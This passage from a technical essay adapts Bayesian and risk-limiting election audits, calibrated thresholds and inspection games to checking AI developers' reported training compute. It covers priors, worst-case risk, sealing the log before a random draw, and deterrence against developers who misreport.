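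The urn method also works with any rule, because the computer applies the rule to a log it has already filled in. Malagon and Rivest (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Election Audits*, accept that Bayesian audits are "not necessarily risk-limiting" but see them as a useful alternative where a risk-limiting audit is impossible. Compute rules could conceivably become complicated enough to make one impossible, since the status of a synthetic-data job can already depend on what later jobs did with the data.

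### How financial auditors arrive at a prior

Financial auditors have long adjusted their samples to what they know about a client. Their standard formula is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the client's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's sample misses it too. The auditor can change only detection risk. If the client has good internal controls, the auditor can accept a higher detection risk, and so use a smaller sample, without raising the audit risk.

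In a worked example from the auditing literature, an auditor wants to be 95% sure that the share of misstatement is below a tolerance of 5%. The audit manual requires 58 clean items when inherent risk and control risk are both high, and 32 when both are medium. This auditor has evidence that both are only medium. That evidence takes the place of 26 clean items, and a Bayesian auditor can express it as a prior. Beta(1, 1) treats every share of misstatement as equally likely. Adding 26 to its second parameter gives Beta(1, 27), and 32 clean items then lead to the same posterior as 58 would have from Beta(1, 1).

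The arithmetic is sound, but the 26 came from the manual, and manuals differ. In a comparison of five organizations, the largest sample in a manual was 2.7 to 15 times the smallest. The smaller sample a manual allows also weakens the worst-case guarantee. With 32 items, there is a 19% chance of accepting accounts in which exactly 5% of the items are misstated.

Auditors can also start from a probability. Suppose a company's software normally checks its sales entries, but staff can switch it off on busy days, and 60% of the transactions on those days went unchecked. An auditor might treat this as a 60% prior probability that more than 5% of the entries are misstated, which corresponds to roughly Beta(1, 10) and a sample of 49. This step looks doubtful, because the share of transactions left unchecked differs from the probability that more than 5% of entries are misstated, and unchecked entries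 may well be correct.

A compute log might have similar controls. For example, the software that assigns jobs to chips could automatically record each job's purpose and prevent staff from editing the record. An inspector could reasonably give a developer credit for that, but would have to decide how many units the control is worth without an established manual.

The prior can also come from last year's audit. If an auditor started from Beta(1, 1) and found 58 clean items, the posterior is Beta(1, 59). Using that unchanged as this year's prior would let the auditor accept the new accounts without checking anything, so auditors discount old results. An auditor who judges 60% of this year's accounts to be comparable with last year's might keep 60% of the weight, which leaves 23 items to check.

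The auditor has to judge how large that discount should be. Derks, Mensink and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Benefits of Discounting Historical Audit Samples using Normalized Power Priors*, try to remove this judgement by using the current data to determine how far to discount the historical data. They find that this makes audits more efficient over time. The method might suit a developer that files similar logs every year. It seems less suitable for a first inspection, or for a developer whose work has changed a lot since the last one.

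### An average can hide the worst case

The 46% risk in the table arises because the auditor starts out with too much trust. Poorvi Vora, a computer scientist at George Washington University, found a problem that remains even when the auditor starts out neutral. Vora (2019) explains in *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* that the upset probability is an average over all the ways an outcome could be wrong, and the errors that are easy to detect pull that average down. Malagon and Rivest (2018) make the same distinction in *Bayesian Election Audits in One Page*, where a risk-limiting audit limits the worst-case risk, whereas a Bayesian audit limits the average risk.

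The Beta(1, 20) prior shows how this would work with a compute log. After 39 draws, the risk depends on the true share of misstated units:

| True share misstated | Chance that 39 units are all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.02% |

The average risk over all the false states, weighted by the prior, is 4.6%. That is within a 5% risk limit, but if the true share is 5%, the risk is almost three times as high, and the inspector cannot know this.

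Vora measured the gap for elections by simulating 1,000 audits of a tied contest with 100,000 votes. The prior gave each candidate the same chance of having won. The auditor looked at 200 ballots, then 400, and kept doubling up to 51,200, stopping as soon as the upset probability was low enough. A tie is the hardest wrong outcome to detect, so the share of audits that accepted the reported winner is an estimate of the worst-case risk:

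| Upset threshold | Estimated worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41.6% |
| 5% | 23.6% |
| 1% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

Over 10,000 runs, Rivest's software gave a risk of 25.3% for the 5% threshold. Vora adds that the risk was even higher in unpublished simulations that checked the evidence more often.

Rivest and Shen conjectured that a Bayesian audit's worst-case risk is never more than some fixed multiple of its threshold, and their first tests were encouraging. They simulated a contest with 10,000 votes in which two misread ballots had reversed the result. Over 1,000 trials, a neutral auditor accepted the wrong winner 7.5% of the time with a 5% threshold, and 3.7% of the time with a 1% threshold. The risk was therefore 1.5 times the first threshold but 3.7 times the second. No fixed multiple could cover every prior, because at 95% trust the two-point audit accepts every report. Rivest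 and Shen's audits compared each ballot with the machine's reading of it, as an inspector would compare units with a log, whereas Vora's looked only at the votes in the sample. Vora's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to compute, but the mechanism behind them can be, as the Beta(1, 20) example shows.

The gap also makes it hard to judge claims that Bayesian audits need smaller samples. In a 2011 contest for a water district in Monterey, California, Stark's risk-limiting method was expected to need 58 ballots and actually used 89. Rivest and Shen's method needed an average of 23 in simulations on the same data. Both methods set a 10% limit, but on different quantities, and Rivest and Shen themselves call such comparisons "apples versus oranges".

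### What Bayesians can say in reply

Bayesians can choose a pessimistic prior. Rivest and Shen describe their auditors as "skeptical Bayesians" who choose a prior for its pessimism rather than its realism. They considered a prior that makes correct machine readings more likely than errors, but decided against it for now because it "may give misleading results exactly when the machine is misbehaving". The same worry applies to a prior that favours the developer, because the more the inspector trusts the developer, the more work the prior saves and the more damage it does if that trust is misplaced.

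A sceptical or neutral prior is harder to define for a compute log. In an election, Rivest requires the prior to treat all the candidates who could win equally, but a compute report has no rival candidate. Two priors look neutral: Beta(1, 1), which treats all shares alike, and the two-point prior with 50% trust. Yet Beta(1, 1) implies a 95% chance that the report is false before anyone has checked a unit. Both priors require 58 clean units, but only because the tolerance and the threshold are both 5%.

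Priors designed for elections can also give bad results when used to check compute reports. For audits that compare ballots with machine readings, Rivest suggests that starting tallies of 50 for a correct reading and 0.5 for each kind of error might be reasonable. In the running example, these tallies would give a Beta(0.5, 50) prior, which puts the upset probability at about 2.4% before the first draw. The inspector would therefore accept the report without checking anything.

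Another answer is to try several priors and see whether the decision changes, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. Rivest and Shen build this into the audit. Each losing candidate could have an auditor whose prior is that the unseen ballots favour that candidate, and the audit would stop only when all the auditors were satisfied. The auditors share one sample, so extra priors don't require separate samples, but they can make the shared sample larger. If inspectors with 10%, 50% and 90% trust shared an audit of the compute log, they would need 101 clean units, although the inspector with 90% trust would need only 15 alone. Sensitivity analysis therefore protects against a bad prior mainly by giving up the smaller sample that a good prior would allow.

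The boldest reply is that inspectors may not need to worry about the worst case. Exact ties are rare in large elections. If a developer's log is wrong through carelessness, there is no particular reason for the share of misstated units to be 5% rather than 1% or 15%. Under Beta(1, 20), only about a fifth of the probability of a false report lies between 5% and 6%. An inspector who plans for exactly 5% is guarding against something that may hardly ever happen, and could perhaps use the time better on another developer.

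This argument is fair for accidental errors. It is much weaker if the developer is hiding a crossing, because the developer then has no reason to misstate more units than necessary, so the true share of misstated units would be close to the tolerance. Vora's own solution keeps the Bayesian calculation but calibrates it for the worst case by putting all the prior weight for wrong outcomes on the one that is hardest to detect.

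## How a Bayesian audit is calibrated to keep a worst-case limit

With a 5% threshold on the upset probability, a Bayesian audit can have a worst-case risk of 13.5%, 25% or 100%, depending on the prior and on how often the auditor checks the evidence. One remedy is a calibrated Bayesian audit, which keeps the prior and lowers the threshold until the worst-case risk is acceptable.

Rivest and Shen proposed Bayesian audits in 2012 but left open how they relate to risk-limiting audits. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) answered this question for two-candidate elections, the simplest kind. Rivest and Stark, who had developed the rival approaches, both worked on the paper.

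### The theorem for two candidates

The theorem applies to an election with two candidates and no invalid votes, where the auditors look at randomly chosen ballots without comparing them with the machine's readings. For any prior for the reported winner's share of the vote and any risk limit α, there is a threshold v such that the risk is at most α if the auditors accept the result only when the upset probability is at most v.

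The proof starts by finding the worst case. Suppose the auditors have drawn n ballots in a particular order, and Y of them are for the reported winner. If the winner's true share is p, the probability of drawing exactly that sequence is

pʸ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ, with y = Y

This probability rises as p rises, until p equals the share in the sample, and then falls. A sequence of ten votes with seven for the reported winner is most probable when p is 70%. If the reported winner didn't really win, p is at most 50%, and over that range the probability is still rising, from 0.035% at p = 40% to 0.098% at p = 50%. So a tie is more likely to produce this sequence than any outright loss.

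The risk is the sum of these probabilities over every sequence that leads the auditors to accept. If the winner leads in all of those sequences, each term is largest at the tie, and so is the sum. (Huang and colleagues have to assume that auditors never accept a sample in which the winner isn't ahead. They were "pretty sure" that this is true of every method they studied, but did not check each one.)

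Loosening the threshold can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged, because the auditors still accept every sequence they would have accepted before, perhaps earlier, and possibly some others. Since tightening has the opposite effect, the auditors can keep tightening the threshold until the risk at the tie is no more than α.

The auditors can meet the risk limit by lowering the upset-probability threshold far enough, as long as every sample they could accept leaves some probability of an upset. They draw a limited number of ballots, so there are only so many possible samples. A threshold below the smallest upset probability among them would stop the auditors from accepting anything, and the risk would be zero. This does not work for "any prior", however. If a prior gives no weight to the reported winner having lost, the upset probability is zero from the start, and no positive threshold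 will stop the auditors from accepting the result.

Since an audit that never accepts anything also keeps the limit, the theorem alone doesn't make calibration useful. What matters is how much stricter the threshold has to be. Huang and colleagues calculated this for an election with 20,000 ballots, in which auditors check the evidence after every ballot and switch to a full count if 2,000 ballots haven't convinced them:

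| Prior for the reported winner's share | Upset threshold that gives a 5% worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all shares equally likely | 0.2% |
| Beta(100, 100), concentrated near a tie | 1.2% |
| Beta(500, 500), more concentrated still | 3.6% |

The flat prior requires by far the strictest threshold, because much of the weight it gives to wrong results falls on landslides, which are easy to detect. The more a prior concentrates on close results, the closer its average risk is to the worst case. These percentages apply only to audits based solely on votes, so an inspector shouldn't use them for a compute log.

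### Putting all the weight on the hardest case

A year earlier, Vora had proposed the extreme version of this, called the risk-maximizing prior. It gives half of the total probability to the results in which the reported winner really won, distributed as in the original prior. The other half goes to a single wrong result, the narrowest possible loss, which is a tie, or a loss by one vote if the number of ballots is odd.

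When the prior contains only one false state, the average risk over false states equals the risk in that state. This is also the worst-case risk, provided that the winner leads in every accepted sample. Vora proves that this condition holds. If no more than half of the sampled ballots are for the reported winner, the sample is at least as likely under a near-tie as under any real victory. The upset probability is then at least 50%, so the auditor can't accept the reported outcome.

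An auditor doesn't have to believe that a wrong result would always be a near-tie. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average*, relate the problem to a least-favorable prior, under which the Bayesian procedure is also the frequentist procedure that does best in the worst case. They otherwise criticize Bayesian audits, arguing that an upset probability doesn't exist until someone invents a prior. That objection is much weaker here, because the limit on false acceptances holds even if the prior is a poor one.

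Some familiar risk-limiting audits are Bayesian audits of this kind. Wald's test, applied to the running example, is a Bayesian audit whose prior puts half its weight on 1% of the units being misstated and half on 5%. The score the inspector updates after each draw is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the sample is if the report is true than if it is false, averaged over the prior.

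The betting tests have a similar interpretation. Huang and colleagues prove that one of them, known as KMart, is identical to a Bayesian audit with a risk-maximizing prior if the auditors put each ballot back before drawing the next. KMart averages the gambler's winnings over bets of every size, and each size of bet corresponds to a possible share of the vote. The same seems to hold for a compute log. A bet of size λ against a 5% misstated share corresponds to a belief that the true share is θ, where

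λ = (0.05 − θ) / 0.0475

For θ = 1%, this gives λ = 0.842, the bet that reproduced Wald's test. A prior over honest developers' error rates therefore divides the stake among many bets. In *A Note on Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two-Candidate Elections*, Morin, McClearn and colleagues describe Vora's audits as the most efficient for the assumed prior, meaning that they need the fewest ballots on average if elections follow it.

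### When the limit is v and when it is v/(1 − v)

With the same prior, the risk limit equals the upset threshold in Vora's audit and is slightly higher in the audit of Huang and colleagues. The difference comes from how the auditor responds to evidence against the reported figure.

Suppose true and false reports are equally likely beforehand, and the auditor accepts only if the upset probability is at most v. For every accepted sequence s,

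P(s | false) ≤ [v / (1 − v)] × P(s | true)

Adding up both sides over all the accepted sequences gives

risk ≤ [v / (1 − v)] × (chance of accepting a true report)

In the audit of Huang and colleagues, the auditor stops sampling early only to accept the report. A true report may therefore be almost certain to pass eventually, so the last factor can be as high as 1. The limit is then v/(1 − v), which is 5.26% for a threshold v of 5%.

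Vora's auditor also stops sampling and begins a full count once the upset probability rises above 1 − v. Some correct results therefore go to a full count, so the last factor in the inequality is less than 1. The two thresholds are symmetric, so the two error rates have the same limit, and the only limit that satisfies the inequality is v. With a 5% threshold, the limit is 5.26% × 95% = 5%.

This last step is an approximation because the upset probability usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Vora's inequalities imply only that the two error rates add up to less than 2v. An inspector who wants a guarantee without approximations can use v/(1 − v) as the risk limit under either rule. For a risk limit of α, the threshold is then α/(1 + α), which is 4.76% when α is 5%. In terms of the Bayes factor, the rule is to accept once it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for the same α.

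Huang and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. If the auditor starts a full count once the upset probability exceeds φ (phi),

α = v(2φ − 1) / (φ − v)

A cautious auditor with v = 5% and φ = 80% has a risk limit of 4%, below the threshold, but sends more correct results to a full count. For the compute log, a full check means investigating 40,000 units, so an inspector would probably prefer to stop early only when accepting the result.

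The formula can be too cautious when auditors cap the sample size. In the election with 20,000 ballots, a risk-maximizing prior and a Bayes factor of 20 produced a worst-case risk of only 3.7%. Because sampling ended at 2,000 ballots, wrong results had fewer chances to pass. The auditors could have relaxed the upset threshold to 6.1% and still kept the risk at 5%.

### From ballots to a compute log

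The proof carries over to a compute log with few changes, although what follows is a derivation from the election result and not a published theorem. Let θ be the true share of misstated units and t the tolerance. If an inspector draws n units in a particular order and k of them are misstated, the probability of that sequence is

θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The probability of drawing a particular sequence of n units, k of them misstated, is highest when θ, the misstated share of the log, equals k/n, and it falls as θ rises above that. Suppose the inspector accepts only samples in which k/n is below t. Among the false states, where θ is t or more, each accepted sequence is then most probable at θ = t. The risk is the sum of the accepted sequences' probabilities, so it also peaks at t. In the running example, a sequence of 110 units with one misstated is about 180 times as probable when 5% of the log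 is misstated as when 10% is.

The step about the threshold needs no change, since a stricter threshold can only remove sequences from the accepted set. So the inspector calculates the risk at 5% and tightens the threshold until that risk is low enough. The argument also holds if the inspector never draws the same unit twice.

Some unusual priors would break the condition on accepted samples. For example, an inspector might believe that developers mislabel either 1% of their units through carelessness or half of them to cheat. If six of the first 100 units are misstated, carelessness is overwhelmingly more probable, so the inspector would accept the report even though the sample is above the 5% tolerance. To prevent this, the plan should explicitly forbid acceptance while the misstated share of the sample is at or above the tolerance.

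Calibration has to correct for two things. One is the inspector's trust in the developer. The two-point prior already has all its weight for a false report on the hardest case. But if the inspector's trust is p instead of 50%, the inequality for the risk picks up another factor:

risk ≤ [v / (1 − v)] × [p / (1 − p)]

At 90% trust and a 5% threshold, the right-hand side is 47%. The actual risk of that audit, which accepts after 15 clean units, was 46%. To bring the risk down to 5%, the inspector has to tighten the threshold to about 0.54%:

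| Trust before the draw | Upset threshold that keeps a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 0.54% |
| 95% | 0.25% |

(These are the upset probabilities after 59 clean units, the number that a 5% risk limit requires. The formula gives 0.55% for 90% trust, which has the same effect because the inspector can't check a fraction of a unit.)

In the first row, a suspicious inspector could keep the risk limit and still accept a report that seems 30% likely to be false. A regulator who finds that unacceptable can require that the worst-case risk and the upset probability each be at most 5%. The suspicious inspector would then need 101 clean units before accepting the report.

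The calibration must also correct for the averaging over false states. With a Beta(1, 20) prior and a 5% threshold, the audit that could accept after 39 units with none misstated, 73 with one or 104 with two had a worst-case risk of about 21%. Lowering the threshold to 1% moves those stopping points to 70, 110 and 145 units and reduces the worst-case risk to 4.9%.

### What the transfer requires

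The derivation depends on four conditions:

- Each unit is either right or wrong. Otherwise a single number, θ, can't describe the state of the log.
- There is only one boundary between true and false reports. If there were several, the inspector would not know at which one the risk peaks.
- The inspector fixes the sampling plan in advance, including the prior, the times at which to look at the evidence and the largest possible sample. Huang and colleagues found that merely requiring at least 300 ballots changed the right threshold for the flat prior from 0.2% to 0.6%.
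- The inspector can fall back on a full check. Rivest, in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, assumes that auditors examine every vote before they reject a result, so they never reject a correct one.

Without a full check, the limit on false acceptances would survive, but some developers with true reports would never be cleared.

The sampling plan also depends on an accurate list of units. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, point out that in elections, errors in the listed batch sizes can void the guarantee if they are proportionally about as large as the margin of victory. They propose estimating how accurate the list is and counting the chance that the estimate is wrong towards the risk limit. An inspector could presumably do the same with a compute log. If there were a 1% chance that the check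 of the list had missed a serious error, the sampling would have to meet a 4% limit to keep the total at 5%.

A renewed search in December 2026 again found no published application to AI compute, but some proposals could supply the sealed log and fair draw that a calibrated audit needs. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. The provider seals a record of each training step, and an auditor then picks steps at random and reruns them. If the set of bad steps was fixed before the random numbers came out, the chance of catching one follows exactly from the sample size. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on random samples from records that the developer has committed to beforehand, which reduces the work of checking. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) borrows the public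 draw from risk-limiting election audits and replaces the dice with a public source of random numbers.

### Partly misstated units and several limits at once

Real units can be partly misstated. A job might spend a tenth of its time generating data for the new model and the rest on something else. A developer could then hide 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP either in 2,000 wholly misstated units or in 20,000 units that are each 10% misstated. The report would be wrong by the same total in both cases, but the samples would be very different. A prior for the total is therefore not enough. The inspector also has to consider how the hidden training is spread across units, and the worst pattern may depend on the prior and the stopping rule.

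If the inspector counted a unit as misstated only when at least half of it was hidden training, all 20,000 units with 10% hidden training would pass, and the risk would be 100%. Counting any unit with a discrepancy as wholly misstated is safe, since the share of affected units can't be smaller than the average misstatement, but it is harsh on developers with small errors. If a developer has 1% errors in a tenth of its units, its average misstatement is only 0.1%, but the inspector would treat 10% of the units as misstated and might never accept the report.

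The betting tests avoid this problem, since they work on the average misstatement however it is spread. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, turns many kinds of election audit into a question about whether the average of a list of non-negative numbers is more than one half. An inspector could do this for the log by giving each unit the value

(1 − x) / 1.9

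where x is the share of the unit that was really training for the new model. The average value is above one half exactly when the average x is below 5%.

Bayesian auditors have made some progress with records that are merely unclear. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (2024) handles smudged or half-filled ballot marks by letting the machine's record include a probability for each possible reading. The resulting family of Bayesian risk-limiting audits can be considerably more efficient. A developer could conceivably record similar probabilities for a synthetic-data job whose status depends on how other teams later used the data.

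When several limits apply at once, there is no longer a single worst case to calibrate against. If a developer reports two models just under the threshold, each unit of other work could be hidden training for the first model, the second, or neither. The log is false if hidden training puts either model over the threshold.

Bayesian audits can go badly wrong in elections with ranked ballots. In an instant-runoff election, officials repeatedly eliminate the weakest candidate and pass on that candidate's votes. In *Ballot-Polling Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections with a Dirichlet-Tree Model*, Everest, Blom and colleagues (2022) constructed elections with 10 candidates and 11,000 ballots to be as hard to audit as possible. In a correct count, candidate B has slightly fewer first preferences than each of eight minor candidates, goes out in the first round, and loses to A. But a random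 sample is very likely to make at least one of the eight look weaker than B. That candidate's votes then go to B, who wins. With an upset threshold of 1%, the Bayesian audits accepted B as the winner up to 86% of the time. A risk-limiting audit would also have difficulty with such close contests, but it would go to a full count instead of accepting the wrong winner. No one yet knows whether the Bayesian version can be calibrated.

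The problem seems much less severe for training compute. Each model has its own tolerance, and a small error about one model doesn't reverse the conclusion about another. The inspector can calibrate a separate audit for each limit, use the same sample for all of them, and accept the log only if it passes every audit. If the report on one model is false, the inspector can accept the log only by wrongly passing that model's audit, which happens at most 5% of the time. The overall risk is therefore also at most 5%, without any correction for the number of models. Stark's method for elections likewise accepts a result only when every test succeeds.

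### A test that works for almost any prior

In an earlier paper, Everest, Blom and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Ranked Voting Elections with Dirichlet-Tree Models*, suggested two ways to obtain a risk limit in complicated cases. One is to work out the worst case, as Huang and colleagues did for two candidates. The other avoids the search for a worst case by using the prior-posterior ratio of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. For each possible share θ of misstated units, it is

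Rₙ(θ) = prior probability of θ / posterior probability of θ after n units

The ratio starts at 1 and grows as evidence against θ builds up. The inspector rules out θ once the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%, and accepts the report after ruling out every share of 5% or more.

To see why this is safe, write the ratio in another way. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the sample averaged over the whole prior, divided by the probability of the sample if θ is the true share:

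Rₙ(θ) = P(sample, averaged over the prior) / P(sample | θ)

Suppose θ is the true share. The average value of the ratio is the sum, over all possible samples, of the ratio times P(sample | θ). The P(sample | θ) terms cancel, leaving the sum of the averaged probabilities of all possible samples, which is 1. The same happens at every new draw, so the ratio for the true share is a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An inspector can accept a false report only by ruling out the true share, so the risk of accepting one is also at most 5%.

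This proof holds wherever the worst case lies and whenever the inspector stops. The prior must be fixed before the draw and give some weight to every possible share. The two-point prior doesn't meet this requirement because it gives no weight to, say, 7%, so the ratio for that share would be zero divided by zero. Beta(1, 20) meets it and lets the inspector accept after 92 clean units, or after 141 units if one is misstated. With the uniform prior, the inspector needs 158 clean units.

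With a Beta(1, 20) prior, the calibrated audit needed only 70 clean units, but it had three stopping points and allowed at most two misstated units. The prior-posterior ratio has to allow for every possible stopping time. It also wastes the 36% of the prior's weight that is on shares of 5% or more, which is no use for betting against a false report.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas put the word "prior" in quotation marks to show that nobody has to believe it. A very inaccurate prior makes the audit longer than an accurate one would, but the guarantee still holds. In one example, an urn held 1,000 balls, 650 of them green, and it took 260 draws to conclude that more than 550 were green. The method also works with three or more colours, so it should be able to handle a log in which units could belong to either of two models. Ranked ballots are computationally difficult because auditors would need a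 fast way to tell when they have ruled out every wrong result.

Everest and colleagues write that such an audit "would not actually be a Bayesian audit", because the decision to stop doesn't depend on the posterior probability of a wrong result. The inspector can still calculate and publish that probability, which is about 0.3% after 92 clean units under a Beta(1, 20) prior.

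## When the developer can respond to the inspection plan

A calibrated audit keeps its risk limit even if the prior is wrong, but a wrong prior can make the upset probability wrong too. Developers may know how inspectors choose their samples, and can take this into account when they decide what to report. The prior leaves this out because it is the inspector's estimate of the share of developers who report falsely, and it assumes that share doesn't depend on the inspection plan.

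Game theorists study this problem through inspection games. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, look for inspection schemes that give the inspected party an incentive to obey the rules, assuming that any violator acts strategically. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present the theory as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, the framework behind the risk limit, to cases where the inspected party chooses which hypothesis is true.

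Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls treating an opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy." Drivers in a hurry can't treat the chance of meeting police like the chance of rain, because the police respond to speeding. An inspector could make the same mistake about a developer. Ten accurate reports in a row may show how the developer behaves when it expects a check of 59 units, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave if the inspector, impressed by the record, checked only 15.

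### The simplest game

Suppose that a false report is worth G to the developer if the inspector accepts it, mostly in avoided duties, and costs F in fines and lost reputation if the inspector detects it. A true report is worth zero. If the chance of detection is p, a false report is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is negative, and the developer does better to tell the truth, when

p > G / (G + F)

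Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

In the running example, a developer hiding a crossing has no reason to misstate more than 5% of the units. If one misstated unit is enough to expose the report, n draws detect it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Aim | Detection needed | Units | Chance of accepting a false report |
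|---|---|---|---|
| Deter, if F = 4G | 20% | 5 | 77% |
| Deter, if F = G | 50% | 14 | 49% |
| Deter, if F = G/4 | 80% | 32 | 19% |
| Keep a 5% risk limit | 95% | 59 | 4.8% |

Concealment may also have costs of its own, which make it easier to deter. If a false report costs K more to prepare than a true one, the threshold falls to (G − K) / (G + F). This follows from the model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing the reports of AI agents. (The paper prints K with the opposite sign, but its own payoff formulas give this version.)

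### Deterring is not certifying

Checking five units is enough to deter a developer that would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if not. But if the developer files a false report anyway, a five-unit audit accepts it 77% of the time. An inspector who began with 50% trust would have only 56% after five clean units. Nearly all the confidence in such an audit therefore comes from the estimates of G and F, which can easily be wrong. If F is really 3G, deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection, but five units give only 23%. This approach avoids a prior about the log, but the inspector has to guess at the developer's motives instead. The 59-unit audit limits the chance of accepting a false report regardless of those motives.

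*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) addresses a similar question in drug regulation. It proposes setting a clinical trial's error level at roughly C/4R, where C is what the trial costs the company and R is what approval is worth. Above C/R, a company could profit from testing drugs that don't work, and nearly all approvals might be mistaken. The factor of four is meant to keep mistaken approvals to a quarter of the total. The equivalent for a compute report would be a risk limit below F/(G + F). This bound is 80% if F = 4G and 20% if F = G/4, so a conventional 5% limit is stricter than needed in both cases.

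A company can also respond without breaking any rule. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that drug companies choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. A developer could keep its total training compute further below the threshold, which would raise the tolerance and shorten the inspection.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a game about two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development, and finds that certifying compliance takes much more monitoring than deterring cheating. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Secretly resuming development is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time. A cheater therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. A country that cheated at that level of monitoring would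 still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing this to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, about 4.5 times the most that either country would pay for. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show how countries could be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating and not enough to certify compliance.

### When both sides know that trust lowers the sample

Take a developer with F = G/4, which tells the truth only if the inspector will check at least 32 units. The inspector uses the two-point prior and accepts a report when the upset probability falls to 5%:

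| Inspector's trust | Units | Chance of detection | Developer's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 99% | true report |
| 50% | 58 | 95% | true report |
| 90% | 15 | 54% | false report |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | false report |

The inspector starts with 50% trust in the developer, which reports truthfully year after year. Trust rises to 90% and the sample shrinks to 15 units, and then a false report becomes worthwhile for the developer. Once the inspector discovers enough false reports, trust falls and the sample grows again. The prior always lags behind the developer's behavior, even though each side is responding sensibly to the other.

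If the developer and inspector ever stopped adjusting to each other, the sample would be about 31 or 32 units, the size at which the developer is indifferent between reporting truthfully and falsely. The inspector would choose that sample if about 21% of reports were false. A heavier penalty of F = 4G would lower the share of false reports to about 6%, but it would also shrink the sample to four or five units. In both cases, 5% of accepted reports would be false, because the inspector's rule allows that many.

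Tsebelis proves a stronger version for police who prefer not to patrol when nobody is speeding. In equilibrium, a heavier fine reduces patrolling but not speeding. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same trade-off when one AI model solves problems and another audits its answers. They add that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so behaviour may not settle there.

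An inspector can break the cycle by announcing a plan and being bound by it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If the inspector commits to drawing 32 units from every developer, however good its record, truthful reporting stays the best response. This commitment is hard to keep after ten years of clean samples, when every inspection looks like a waste of money, but a risk limit written into regulation would help. The fixed sample may be the reason for a developer's good record, which is a good answer to the complaint that it ignores that record.

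A prior could still reduce the number of units the inspector checks, as long as the plan sets a minimum sample size. In this example, the inspector could check 32 units instead of 59, which corresponds to about 79% prior trust in the developer, without tempting the developer to misreport. A sample smaller than 32 would create that temptation, so the trust would no longer be justified.

### Sealing the log before the draw

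These detection rates assume that the developer can't predict which units the inspector will check. If the developer learns the selection while it can still edit the log, it can correct those entries and leave the others alone, and a sample of any size will show no errors.

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports in 12 rounds, some of which are audited. When the company knew which rounds would be audited, it reported honestly in those and added five percentage points to its figures in the rest, so the auditor saw no discrepancy. The company lost this advantage when the auditor published the rule for choosing the rounds but kept the result of the draw private.

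The developer must therefore seal the compute log before anyone draws the random numbers that determine which units the inspector investigates. The sample size and stopping rule can be public from the start. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider paid to fine-tune a model likewise commits to its records before the customer checks a random selection of them. If the provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking 10 random blocks detects the tampering about 65% of the time.

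Sealing also gives honest developers a deadline for correcting entries that have become wrong, such as a synthetic-data job logged as research. Corrections made before then would carry no penalty.

Munich's public transport system shows how predictable inspections can lose money. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model, fines should just cover the cost of inspections. One of Avenhaus's explanations for the shortfall is that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

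### How repeated audits add up

Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection, even if a single inspection has only a small chance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found this effect in simulations of a method for detecting training runs from a data centre's power use. The best evasion strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the method detected at least 87% of the runs that used it.

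If an inspector drew five units a year from the same sealed log, the chance of exposing a false report would be 23% after one year and 72% after five. Repeated draws help in this way only if a misstated unit counts against the report whenever the inspector finds it. But under the clean-sample rule, drawing again after a failure gives a false report another chance to pass.

Detection over five years also deters less than detection now, because the developer may keep what it gained in the meantime. If it keeps all of G, the expected gain from a false report is G − pF, so the chance of detection has to exceed G/F. With F = 4G, that threshold is 25%, which requires checking six units instead of five. With F = G/4, even certain detection wouldn't deter a false report.

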